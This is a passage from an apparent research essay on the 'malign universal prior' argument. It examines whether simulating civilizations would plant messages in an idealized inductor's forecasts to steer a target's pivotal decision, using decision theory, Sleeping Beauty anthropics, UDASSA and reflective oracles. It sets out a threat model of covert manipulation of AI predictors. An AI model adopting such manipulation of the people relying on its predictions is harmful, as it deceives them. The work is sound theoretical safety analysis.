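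Nostalgebraist was not persuaded, and pointed out that in applied mathematics, ignoring a small effect sometimes causes a small error and sometimes gives an entirely wrong picture. For example, a thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing behaves differently from the rest, and a theory that omits this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. Simulators who approximate the inductor have a model that contains a cruder model of themselves, which contains a still cruder model of the inductor. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small through all these levels. The defender agreed that this was the central question, and guessed that the errors usually stay small.

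In the toy case the simulators can tolerate large errors in their estimate of the inductor's probability. They only need to know that the target prefers to act when a 1 looks likely enough, and that their share of 2/7 may exceed the target's threshold. Nostalgebraist's worry is more serious when the right bit depends on fine details of what the target will ask, which may happen if the simulators plan to mislead only once in a very long sequence.

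Another reply is that the universal prior can be approximated from below. A single Turing machine can run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps, then the first three for three steps, and so on, adding a program's weight to a string whenever the program outputs it. The totals never decrease, and they converge on the universal prior. In the toy case, a target who consults this machine early gives 1 a probability of zero, while one who waits until the 11-bit program has reached the simulators' bit gives 1 a probability of 2/7. So the simulators can causally influence an inductor in a computable universe if it runs for long enough.

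Nostalgebraist answers that nobody can compute how close the totals are at a given moment, so a target has little reason to trust them. This is a good objection to using the method, and the simulators need a target who uses it. But the objection doesn't reduce the simulators' power over anyone who does use it.

The simulators also have to guess which substitute the target uses, because more than one is possible. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that it never learns, by always choosing the next bit to be the one the predictor considers less likely. Different computable predictors can fail on different sequences, and their predictions may not converge even with more data.

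The efficiency argument is weaker against an inductor that only reasons about the simulators. One defender of the malign-prior argument says that good methods of induction do not all favour fast computations, and gives physics as an example. Physicists accept theories whose exact predictions would take far too long to compute, and then look for approximations. An inductor that does the same can give a slow universe a high weight and estimate what happens in it. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore rules out most of the simulators' causal influence in universes like ours, but leaves open an acausal influence of uncertain size.

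### Reflective oracles

Some of nostalgebraist's difficulty comes from self-reference. Giving every program access to the universal prior does not help, because the prior over these more powerful programs is different and more complicated. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle, because the best predictor for the programs that use the oracle is always too hard for those programs to compute.

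Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A machine may ask whether a given machine returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if the given machine uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

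A machine can ask an oracle whether it is more likely than not to return 1, and then do the opposite. If its probability of returning 1 were above one half, the oracle would always say yes and the machine would always return 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would always say no and the machine would always return 1. The only consistent value is one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove with a fixed-point theorem that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

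With a reflective oracle, the simulators and the inductor can query the oracle about each other without an endless nest of simulations. Fallenstein and colleagues left the details of such an inductor to later work. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues describe how a machine can estimate another machine's output probabilities by repeatedly halving the range in which they may lie. The machine uses only the other's description and never simulates it.

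Kusum shows that the class of hypotheses also has the closure property that nostalgebraist found missing. The class contains the predictor that weighs the hypotheses, along with any hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts. One such hypothesis could describe a civilization that looks at the inductor's forecast and then decides what to write. The inductor gives this hypothesis positive weight, which halves with each bit needed to specify how the hypothesis uses the forecasts.

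Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the idea to agents that predict whole universes containing themselves. They prove that such agents can predict one another consistently, including predictions about each other's predictions, without limit. In principle, then, a target and its simulators could reason correctly about each other.

A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggested that the problem of malign programs would disappear once researchers had a good theory of reflection. The usual guarantees for Solomonoff induction cover only computable worlds, and a world that responds to an exact inductor's predictions is not computable. Christiano doubted the suggestion because malign agents could still choose to mislead the target only on important decisions that give it no useful feedback. Replacing Solomonoff induction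 with a reflective oracle therefore seemed to him to leave the same problem.

Kusum's theorems support Christiano on this point, although they strengthen the guarantees. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while something uses the inductor's forecasts to choose the odd bits. The ordinary universal prior can go wrong about the even bits infinitely often, but the reflective predictor eventually learns the rule. If the rule and a fixed constant together take 100 bits to specify, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability below one half at most 138 times. But this bound, like the one for the ordinary prior, still allows an error on the bit that decides the target's future.

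### Whether the fixed points carry information

A participant in the 2024 discussion objected that a reflective oracle would leave the simulators with nothing useful to send. If a civilization can foresee the outcome of its own action and then do the opposite, the result is a version of the grandfather paradox. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox by making the outcome random, so the participant suspected that any message sent through the prior would be little more than noise.

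We can check this in the toy case. Let w be the probability that the simulators write 1, so the inductor assigns a probability of 2w/7 to seeing a 1. Suppose the simulators look at this forecast and write 1 if it is below 1/7 and 0 if it is above. If w were 1, the forecast would be 2/7 and they would write 0. If w were 0, the forecast would be 0 and they would write 1. The only consistent value is w = 1/2, so the bit is a coin toss, as the critic feared.

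Simulators who only want the target to act have no reason to behave like this. They write 1 whatever the forecast is, so w is 1, the forecast is 2/7, and the bit has the same influence as before. Noise comes from a conflict between the forecast and the act. It could return if the target tried to frustrate the simulators, or if two civilizations wanted opposite things.

Now suppose the simulators conform to the forecast, writing 1 if it is above 1/7 and 0 if it is below. Then 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent values of w. A defender of the malign-prior argument observed that a situation with several fixed points can still convey a lot of information. For example, narrowing 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages to two consistent ones conveys 99 bits. The critic conceded that equilibria can be informative and asked for a formal model of the whole situation.

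Even a complete model would be an idealization. Reflective oracles are not computable, although Wyeth and colleagues show that some are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can approach their answers but there is no way to compute how close it is. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) regard this as an advantage because it yields an approximation that can be stopped at any time. They also call the model's unlimited use of computation its main limitation. These results show that mutual prediction between the simulators and an inductor is consistent, but not that crude approximations on both sides would behave like the ideal.

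An inductor that relies on a reflective oracle need not run the simulators, so on the causal view they have no influence over it unless the oracle itself works by running programs. If they write 1 whatever the forecast is, the logical view fits, because the forecast is 2/7 as a result of their reasoning ending in 1. If they conform to the forecast, their reasoning is compatible with either bit, and the oracle's choice of fixed point determines which bit they write.

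## What causal decision theory tells the simulators to do

Simulators who follow causal decision theory (CDT) have a reason to write their message only if they might be the run instance, because what the base instance writes never affects the target. Neither instance can tell which it is, so what CDT recommends depends on how likely they think it is that a machine is running them.

### An example with a cost and a gain

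Suppose that each instance that writes the message uses resources that could have produced 1 unit of value for the simulators elsewhere. If the run instance writes it, the target does something in the inductor's universe that is worth 10 units to the simulators, who care about what happens in both universes. A base instance always exists, and an inductor that runs the simulators exists with probability r.

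Writing loses 1 if the simulators are the base instance and gains 9 if they are the run instance. If c is their credence that they are the run instance, the expected effect of writing is 9c − (1 − c), or 10c − 1. Under CDT they should write when c is greater than 1/10.

Simulators who are sure they are the base instance have a c of zero, so they refuse however large r is, even if they are certain that an inductor somewhere is running a copy of them.

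The thirder rule sets c by counting instances. If r is 20 per cent, 100 situations like theirs contain 100 base instances and, on average, 20 run instances, so c is 20/120. In general, c is r/(1 + r), which exceeds 1/10 when r exceeds 1/9.

The halfer rule keeps the probability that the inductor exists at r, even though its existence would mean a second instance of the simulators. The rule divides that probability equally between the two instances, so c equals r/2 and the simulators write only when r exceeds 1/5.

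Someone who could fix a single policy for every instance before finding out whether there is an inductor would arrive at the same threshold as under the thirder rule. A policy of writing loses 1 for certain in the base universe, and with probability r the run instance adds 9. The policy has an expected value of 9r − 1, which is positive when r exceeds 1/9.

| r | Value of a policy of writing | Thirder credence | Expected effect for a thirder | Halfer credence | Expected effect for a halfer |
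|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.55 | 4.8% | −0.52 | 2.5% | −0.75 |
| 15% | 0.35 | 13.0% | 0.30 | 7.5% | −0.25 |
| 30% | 1.70 | 23.1% | 1.31 | 15.0% | 0.50 |

At 15 per cent, simulators who combine CDT with the halfer rule refuse to write, although a policy of writing would have been worth 0.35 to them.

### Why the thirder rule matches the best policy

Under the thirder rule, the expected effect of writing is 10r/(1 + r) − 1, which equals (9r − 1)/(1 + r). This is the policy's value divided by the expected number of instances. Since that number is positive, the expected effect and the policy's value always have the same sign.

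The names of the rules come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and erase her memory of Monday in between. Halfers think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because she already knew she would wake at least once. Thirders think it should be 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads. In the simulators' case, the inductor's existence corresponds to tails, because it adds a second instance indistinguishable from the first.

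Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved that the match holds for a class of problems he calls additive games. In an additive game, Beauty's acts do not affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and each act's effect on her total payout is independent of her other acts. In these games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected payout, as calculated before the coin toss, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not.

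In the proof, the Sunday perspective weights Beauty's action at a given waking in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's credence that she is at that waking is proportional to the same probability, so she weights the wakings as she did on Sunday. A halfer divides the weight of a coin result among all the wakings that follow it, so she gives too little weight to results that lead to many wakings. In the simulators' case, the result with more instances is the one in which the message works.

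The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed in 2004 that a bookmaker can offer a halfer who follows CDT a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her $15 on tails and costs her $15 on heads. At each waking she accepts another that pays $10 on heads and costs $10 on tails, which a halfer considers fair. (The bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive.) If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way. The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that no such set of bets works against thirders who follow CDT but, as Conitzer notes, also found one that works against thirders who follow evidential decision theory. So the thirder rule's protection against guaranteed losses here depends on combining it with CDT.

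The simulators' example is additive because only the run instance's message affects the target, and each instance bears its own loss. A long series of decisions might not be additive, because an inductor may stop running a program that has made a wrong prediction. A message sent today can therefore affect whether there is a run instance tomorrow.

The comparison with Beauty is also imperfect, because the simulators have no equivalent of her Sunday. On Sunday, before any of her wakings, Beauty can bind herself to a policy, which will cause her to follow it at each waking. CDT would therefore recommend that she adopt the best policy then. The simulators' two instances have separate histories from the first moment, so ancestors who passed a law in favour of writing would bind only the descendants in their own universe. Nobody in either universe can causally bring about the policy worth 9r −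 1. Simulators who follow CDT act in accordance with that policy only if they have the right credence about where they are.

### The absent-minded driver

A puzzle about a forgetful driver shows how closely the match depends on that credence. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning his way home. Leaving the motorway at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. If he plans to exit, he will do so at the first junction and get 0, so he plans to continue and get 1. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting has an expected value of 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned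 nothing new and his preferences have not changed.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent with each other. If the driver can randomize and continues with probability p at each junction, his plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. Over three trips on this plan, he reaches the first junction three times and the second twice on average, so under the thirder rule his credence that he is at the first is 3/5. Exiting now is then worth 2/5 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction, given his chances of continuing or exiting at the second, and 1 at the second. This also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Under the halfer rule, his credence that he is at the first junction is 2/3. Continuing then seems better by 1/3, so he would always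 continue and get 1 instead of the 4/3 his plan was worth.

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the driver's choices match because he cannot remember. The simulators' choices match because the two instances carry out the same computation. This difference does not matter under CDT. In both cases the agent decides for one place only, treats what happens at the other as given, and needs a credence about which place she is in.

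### Messages that work only together

The thirder rule gives no such guarantee when the value of one act depends on what other instances do. Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty wakes exactly three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if she does so twice and $100 if she does so three times. She assumes that her choices on the other two days match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her payout from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. So under CDT she presses Right every time and ends up with $100, instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left.

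This game has no coin, and everyone agrees that she should think each day equally likely, so her credences cannot be at fault. In a variation, Beauty plays this game with a probability of 99 per cent, and otherwise plays a simpler one that pays $100 for each press of Left. If she mixes up the two probabilities, she will press Left and do better. Conitzer concludes that a credence can lead to good results without being correct. The thirder rule's success in additive games is some evidence for it, but a halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she need not maximize what she expected on Sunday.

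The simulators could face a similar problem. Suppose the target runs their program on two machines as a precaution, and acts only if both output a 1. If the inductor exists, there are then two run instances, and each loses 1 by writing. If r is 1/2, a policy of writing is worth 3. A thirder's credence that she is in one of the two machines is also 1/2. Her expectation about the other instances is self-confirming. If she expects them to write, the expected effect of writing is 4, so she writes. If she expects them to refuse, her message would achieve nothing, so she refuses too.

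CDT can also lead these simulators to write too often. If r is 1/10, a policy of writing loses 0.2 on average. But a simulator who expects the others to write assigns credence 1/6 to being in one of the machines, where her refusal would forfeit the whole 10. The expected effect of writing is then 0.67, so she keeps writing. Each run instance credits itself with the entire gain, although producing it takes two.

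Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues explain this pattern in general terms in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). A forgetful player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities with which she takes each act, and the best policy maximizes it. A thirder who follows CDT has no reason to leave a policy if it is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point of the polynomial, where, roughly, no small change in the probabilities would help. The best policy is always such a point, but there may be others, as when all the simulators refuse. In the original example, the polynomial is linear, so if a small change helps, the largest possible change in the same direction also helps.

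*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game of this kind has at least one policy that a player following CDT has no reason to leave. It also observes that she could never have planned the change she considers under CDT, because it requires acting differently in situations she cannot tell apart. Simulators who follow CDT likewise ask what would happen if this instance wrote and the other did whatever it is going to do, although the two always do the same thing.

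### Counting instances across universes

Even in the additive case, the thirder rule requires counting instances. This is simple for Beauty, who wakes a known number of times in one laboratory. But the simulators' instances are in different universes, and nobody knows how many universes contain an inductor that would run them. If infinitely many do, credence cannot be spread equally over all the instances, because equal positive shares would add up to more than one.

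An alternative to counting observers is UDASSA (universal distribution and absolute self-selection assumption), which Wei Dai originated in the late 1990s and has since rejected. UDASSA applies the universal prior to the question of which observer one is. The shorter the program that outputs an observer's experiences, the more likely one is to be that observer. Supporters usually suppose that such a program has one part that computes a universe and another that finds the observer in it. The weights of all the programs add up to no more than one, so infinitely many observers cause no difficulty.

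UDASSA weights each instance of the simulators by the length of the programs that output its experiences. For the base instance, a program computes the simulators' universe and locates them in it. For the run instance, a program must compute the inductor's universe, find the machine, decode another universe from its voltages, and then locate the simulators. If this takes d more bits, the run instance has 2^(−d) times the weight of the base instance. In the example, simulators who follow CDT then write only when r × 2^(−d) exceeds 1/9. With 3 extra bits, r must exceed 8/9, and with 4 or more they refuse even if they are certain that the inductor exists.

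The size of d depends on both universes, and d could be small or even negative if the inductor's universe were the simpler one. But simulators influence the universal prior because their universe has a very short description. This also makes the base instance easy to specify, which gives them more reason to think they are the base instance. In Christiano's 2021 story, a civilization takes the brevity of its physics as a sign that someone may be computing it. Under UDASSA, however, observers should expect to find themselves in simple universes anyway, so brevity alone is much weaker evidence of an inductor.

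With these weights, the planner's choice also no longer matches the best policy. If r is 1 and d is 4, a policy of writing is worth 8, but the run instance has a credence of only 1/17, so the expected effect of writing is about −0.41. The two match again if the planner counts the run instance's costs and gains at a sixteenth of their size. Dai and Christiano have both been willing to treat such weights as a measure of how much one cares about something, which would justify the discount. Yet most of the gain comes from what the target does in its own universe, and it is hard to see why that should matter less because a civilization inside one of the target's machines takes many bits to find.

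Critics of UDASSA object that an observer's address has nothing to do with who one is likely to be. Suppose you wake in one of two identical rooms, with a duplicate of you in the other, and one room takes 1 bit more to specify. UDASSA implies that you are twice as likely to be in the room with the shorter address. If you are both offered a bet that wins $30 in that room and loses $50 in the other, each of you expects to gain about $3.33, so you both accept and together lose $20. Simulators who use UDASSA to decide whether to write risk the same sort of collective loss.

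### Whether the run instance has the same evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the simulators' experiences give them no clue about where they are. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a blog post from late 2025, examines an argument that could undermine this assumption. Computationalists hold that what a system experiences depends only on the computation it carries out. Physicalists, as the post uses the term, identify experience with a specific physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field.

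The argument is that a Solomonoff inductor should favour physicalism. To predict someone's observations, it needs a physical theory, a pointer to a region of space and time, and a bridge that translates the physical state of that region into experience. Under physicalism, the bridge has to identify one kind of physical pattern. Under computationalism, it also has to interpret every layer between the hardware and the mind, including electrical components, logic gates, machine code and programs, and each layer makes the description longer.

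If the simulators accept this argument, they might conclude that a civilization on the target's chips would have different experiences from theirs, or none, and that they must therefore be the base instance. CDT would then recommend not writing. But the run instance carries out the same computation, so it falsely reaches the same conclusion and does not write either. If an inductor exists, the simulators forgo a gain of 10 because a theory that is true in the base universe misleads the copy that could have acted.

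The post itself questions the argument, suggesting that there may be a simple account of what it is for a physical system to carry out a computation. In that case the layers would add little, though the post notes that nobody has produced such an account. A reader adds that a physicalist theory may need a separate clause for each new material a mind can run on. If computationalism is right, the simulators can't tell from their experiences whether they are on a chip, and they again face the question of how to set c.

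### Whether uncertainty about location rescues causal decision theory

Some defenders of CDT use the same kind of uncertainty to explain why a CDT agent may take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating you, you may be the simulation. Suppose you give this a 50% chance, and both versions of you care about how much money the real one gets. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this generalizes to other problems.

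Critics answer that this defence fails for agents who care only about themselves. A simulated agent who will vanish after choosing doesn't care what the real one finds in the box, so taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if she is real and loses her nothing if she isn't. The same objection applies to simulators who care only about their own instance, since the target's act doesn't benefit them. But such simulators would have little reason to send messages to other universes. The civilizations that Christiano and Xu describe want to influence what happens elsewhere, which is the kind of preference the defence requires.

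Both instances of the simulators want the same outcomes, and only one of them can affect the target. Simulators who think they may be that one have an ordinary causal reason to write. Uncertainty about location gives selfish deterministic twins no such reason to cooperate, since CDT tells an agent to defect whichever twin she is.

They also avoid a problem that arises when twins can tell themselves apart. Giving one twin a red hat and the other a blue one need not make their choices any less similar, and CDT still tells both to defect. If the simulators could tell which instance they were, the best plan would be for the run instance to write and the base instance to refuse, because a message in the base universe achieves nothing. This plan is worth 9r, 1 more than having both write. CDT recommends this plan, so its advice to simulators who know they are the base instance is sound as long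 as the run instance also knows its position.

The more damaging objection is that a prediction need not involve a simulation. A predictor might rely on your genes or on how similar people have behaved, in which case you can't be a simulation it is running. An inductor that only reasons about the simulators is a predictor of this kind. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an inductor runs them, and a 60 per cent chance that one instead infers correctly what they will write. In either case, the gain is 10 if they write. The base instance loses 1 regardless, the chance of a run adds 0.45, and the chance of a correct inference adds 6, so a policy of writing is worth 5.45. Simulators who follow CDT and the thirder rule consider only the 5 per cent chance of a run, and refuse to write because it is below the threshold of 1/9.

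A defender of CDT could reply that a sufficiently detailed inference contains the simulators' deliberation, and that the simulators may be the deliberators inside it. This would raise their credence that their decision affects the target. But they would also have to take seriously the possibility that their history and surroundings are only premises in someone's reasoning, and the reply does not cover inductors that use only a rule of thumb.

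Critics add that the defence gives the wrong reason even when its advice is right. Someone who had played Newcomb's problem a hundred times with toy money, and had found the box full whenever she took it alone, would take one box when the money was real, without needing to settle whether she was a simulation. This objection has less force against the simulators. Christiano's civilization has learned things about its physics that lead it to ask whether someone is computing it, and it would have reason to ask even if nobody had ever disputed CDT.

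How often such a civilization should write under CDT depends on the stakes as well as on r. If the gain is G times the value of the resources the message uses, a thirder should write when r exceeds 1/(G − 1). If the odds that a machine is running them are one in a million, the target's act has to be worth slightly more than a million times as much as those resources. A civilization that can write its message with a negligible part of its resources, and hopes to influence the future of another universe, might think it worthwhile. Under UDASSA, 20 extra bits for the run instance would raise the required gain by another factor of about a million.

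Some critics of CDT reject the question of which instance the simulators are. On their view, if two exact copies have the same evidence, "you" refers to both until they observe something different, so there is no fact about location for c to measure. Armstrong (2011) similarly bases what he calls anthropic decision theory on agents' beliefs about how their decisions are linked. If the simulators think of themselves this way, a decision to write is a decision in every instance at once. Its value is 9r − 1, which they can calculate without assigning a probability to being on the machine.

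## What evidential, functional and updateless decision theory tell them to do

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what she would expect if she learned that she had chosen it. The simulators' instances always choose alike, so an instance that learns that it writes also learns that every other instance does. Suppose, as before, that each message brings a loss of 1, that the run instance's message also brings a gain of 10, and that an inductor that runs the simulators exists with probability r. Writing is then worth −1 if there is no such inductor and 8 if there is one, because both instances lose 1 and the run instance's message adds 10.

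Under the halfer rule, the simulators' credence that the inductor exists stays at r, so the expected value of writing is

8r − (1 − r) = 9r − 1.

They write when r exceeds 1/9, which is also when a policy of writing is worthwhile.

Under the thirder rule, the possibility with an inductor counts double because it contains two instances. The credence that the inductor exists is then 2r/(1 + r), and the expected value of writing is

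8 × 2r/(1 + r) − (1 − r)/(1 + r) = (17r − 1)/(1 + r).

This is positive when r exceeds 1/17. These simulators count the second instance twice, once when they raise their credence in the inductor and again when they attribute both instances' actions to their own choice. If r is 8 per cent, they expect to gain 0.33 by writing, although a policy of writing loses 0.28 on average.

*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) shows how a bookmaker can exploit this double counting. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet that pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails. At each waking, the bookmaker offers her another bet that costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT expects to accept at both wakings if the coin landed tails, so she weighs a one-third chance of losing $20 against a two-thirds chance of winning $10. She considers this fair and accepts if the bookmaker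 adds a few cents. She then loses about $5 overall however the coin lands, because on heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice.

Briggs argues that EDT agents should use the halfer rule, which protects them from such bets if they expect to bet the same way at all wakings they can't tell apart. But Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant in which an EDT agent accepts a guaranteed loss under either rule. The halfer rule therefore doesn't always protect EDT agents, even though it gives the same value as the policy calculation in the simulators' example.

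EDT also handles messages that work only in combination. Tewolde and colleagues pair it with a version of the halfer rule and let the player consider changing her action at every point she can't distinguish from the present one. The simulators can't distinguish any of their decision points from one another, so they are in effect choosing a policy. If the target acts only when two machines both output a 1, they compare writing everywhere with refusing everywhere. This prevents them from getting stuck, as simulators who follow causal decision theory (CDT) can, with each refusing because it expects the others to refuse.

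An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) gets 9r − 1 without assigning a probability to being the run instance. She sets the output of her decision procedure and treats what she observes as an input to it, not as a reason to revise r. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she compares the policies directly and gets the same result. She would make the EDT thirder's mistake if she first raised r by counting instances and then attributed what both instances do to her choice.

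### A target that only reasons about the simulators

Now suppose that no machine ever runs the simulators, but with probability r a target correctly infers whichever bit they would write, without reproducing their deliberation. Matolcsi describes such a person, who lives in an unsimulated world, faces a pivotal decision and is swayed only by reasoning about what simulators would do.

Only the base instance exists in this case. If it writes, it loses 1, and the simulators gain 10 if there is a target. EDT, FDT and UDT all value writing at 10r − 1 and recommend it when r exceeds 1/10. The threshold is slightly lower than 1/9 because there is no run instance to lose anything. Halfers and thirders agree, since there is only one place the simulators could be. Under CDT, writing is worth −1 whatever r is, because nothing the base instance does affects the target.

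When a machine may be running the simulators, CDT with the thirder rule gives the same advice as FDT for every value of r. But if the target only reasons about them, no rule for assigning credence makes CDT agree with the other theories. Even if the simulators are certain that the target exists, writing is worth −1 under CDT and 9 under the others.

CDT also wouldn't lead the simulators' ancestors to bind them to write. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, asks whether civilizations that can never interact have reason to help one another. He points out that a CDT agent has reason to commit herself in advance only if the copy or prediction of her will be based on her future self, so that her commitment causally affects it. The simulators' ancestors have no such causal link to the target.

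Simulators who favour CDT but are not certain of it might still write. Oesterheld suggests that someone with some credence in the rival theories should give weight to what those theories recommend. If the simulators have credence k in the rival theories and can compare value across theories, writing is worth k(10r − 1) − (1 − k), or 10rk − 1. If they are sure that the target exists (r = 1), any credence above 10 per cent is enough.

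The table shows when each theory recommends writing. One column covers simulators who are sure they are the base instance. Even in that case, a machine may be running a copy of them that is equally sure, perhaps because both accepted the same mistaken argument.

| Theory | Sure they are the base instance | Possibly run | Only reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirder rule | Never | r > 1/9 | Never |
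| CDT, halfer rule | Never | r > 1/5 | Never |
| EDT, halfer rule | r > 1/9 | r > 1/9 | r > 1/10 |
| EDT, thirder rule | r > 1/9 | r > 1/17 | r > 1/10 |
| FDT and UDT | r > 1/9 | r > 1/9 | r > 1/10 |

EDT thirders stop double counting once they are sure of their location, because they no longer have a reason to raise r. For EDT halfers, the table uses Briggs's version of the rule, in which learning one's location leaves r unchanged. In David Lewis's version, Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Simulators who used his version would lower their credence in the inductor once they were sure they were the base instance, and would write only if r exceeded 1/5.

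If the simulators have seen something that only the base instance could see, they can be sure they are the base instance, and they should refuse under all these theories. The run instance would have seen something else, so its decision responds to a different input and it could still write. The base instance's refusal is little evidence about that decision, because the reason for refusing doesn't apply to the run instance.

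### Whether the choice is still news

EDT recommends writing only if the simulators' choice gives them new evidence about what the target will do. Oesterheld uses a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter to show how easily this condition can fail. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each player gets $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate. When the players know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is evidence that the others will cooperate, so EDT recommends cooperating.

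In a variation, a postal worker who has learned to predict the replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so under EDT she defects. The other players hear similar predictions and defect for the same reason. Oesterheld concludes that a "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

The simulators could lose this power by studying the target too closely. Let p be the probability that an existing target infers a 1 if they write, and q the probability that it infers a 1 if they refuse. Under EDT, writing is worth 10r(p − q) − 1 more than refusing. If they don't know which bit the target has inferred, p may be close to 1 and q close to 0. But if their model of the target shows them the bit, p and q are almost equal, and writing loses about 1 whichever bit they see. EDT simulators who have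 looked will therefore refuse, and a target who reasons well about them will infer that they refuse.

They would do better not to look at which bit the target expects. To decide what to write, they need to know only how the target would respond to each bit. Under UDT they could look safely, because they would follow a policy of writing whatever their model showed, and a target who inferred this policy would expect a 1.

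EDT simulators can also know too much about themselves to compare their options. If they were already certain that they would refuse, they would give writing a probability of zero, and ordinary conditional probability is undefined given an event of probability zero. They therefore have to remain at least slightly uncertain about their decision until they make it.

A weak correlation may be enough if there are many agents. In Oesterheld's example, if your cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more to cooperate. But the simulators may gain less from large numbers than his cooperators do. Suppose there are a million civilizations, and a target acts if the share of them that it expects to write exceeds some threshold. The simulators think this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100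 per cent. If their writing is evidence that the share is one percentage point higher, it raises the probability that the target acts by one percentage point, which is worth 0.1, less than the cost of the message. Even if the target certainly exists, writing is worthwhile only if it is evidence that the share is more than ten points higher.

Oesterheld also argues that when someone acts for a particular reason, the act is no evidence about people who don't accept that reason. A civilization that writes because EDT recommends it learns something about other civilizations that reason this way, but little about those that follow CDT. If the target makes a single estimate for both kinds, the civilization's choice will correlate less with that estimate than with the choices of other EDT civilizations.

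### What depends on the choice

Under FDT, the choice doesn't have to provide new information, but the target's conclusion must depend on the simulators' decision procedure. This is plausible for a run instance, which carries out the same computation as the base instance, but less clear for a target that only reasons. The latter might correctly predict a 1 from a rule of thumb, such as "civilizations with simple physics usually write", and would have predicted a 1 even if these particular simulators had refused. EDT may still count the correlation, but FDT doesn't, because the prediction doesn't depend on their decision.

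FDT's threshold of 1/10 in the table therefore assumes that the target would have reached a different conclusion if the procedure had returned a different output. If this is true of only a quarter of the possible targets, writing is worth 2.5r − 1, so r has to exceed 2/5.

No accepted test determines which targets belong in that quarter. Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of logically impossible suppositions, and they discuss two incomplete attempts at one, the first based on graphs and the second on proof searches.

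Oesterheld gives an example in which EDT and FDT can disagree. A reliable predictor has forecast whether you will raise your arm, and tells you that the hundredth digit of pi is 7 if you raise it and 1 if you don't. Oesterheld says that you can determine the digit, as long as you don't already know it. For EDT, raising your arm is evidence that the digit is 7. But someone can work out the digit without considering your decision, so on a stricter account of dependence you have no control over it, and FDT would tell you to ignore the digit when you choose. Whether the simulators influence a reasoning target in this stricter sense depends on how the target reaches its conclusion.

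Meulemans and colleagues propose avoiding the difficulty with an agent that follows a form of EDT and predicts the consequences of an act by conditioning a Bayesian model on the act. The model connects the agent's beliefs about its own policy with its beliefs about similar agents, so it can take their similarity into account without supposing that its algorithm returned something it did not. Simulators who reasoned this way could assign writing a value of 10r − 1 without a theory of impossible suppositions. They would still face the problem EDT has when an agent knows too much.

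### Uncertainty about mathematics

UDT needs a starting point from which to judge policies, and in the simulators' case r has to be uncertain at that point. But whether an inductor exists may be a matter of logic. Simulators who care about every computable universe want to know whether some program computes a universe containing a suitable target. That is a mathematical question, and someone who could answer all such questions would set r at 0 or 1.

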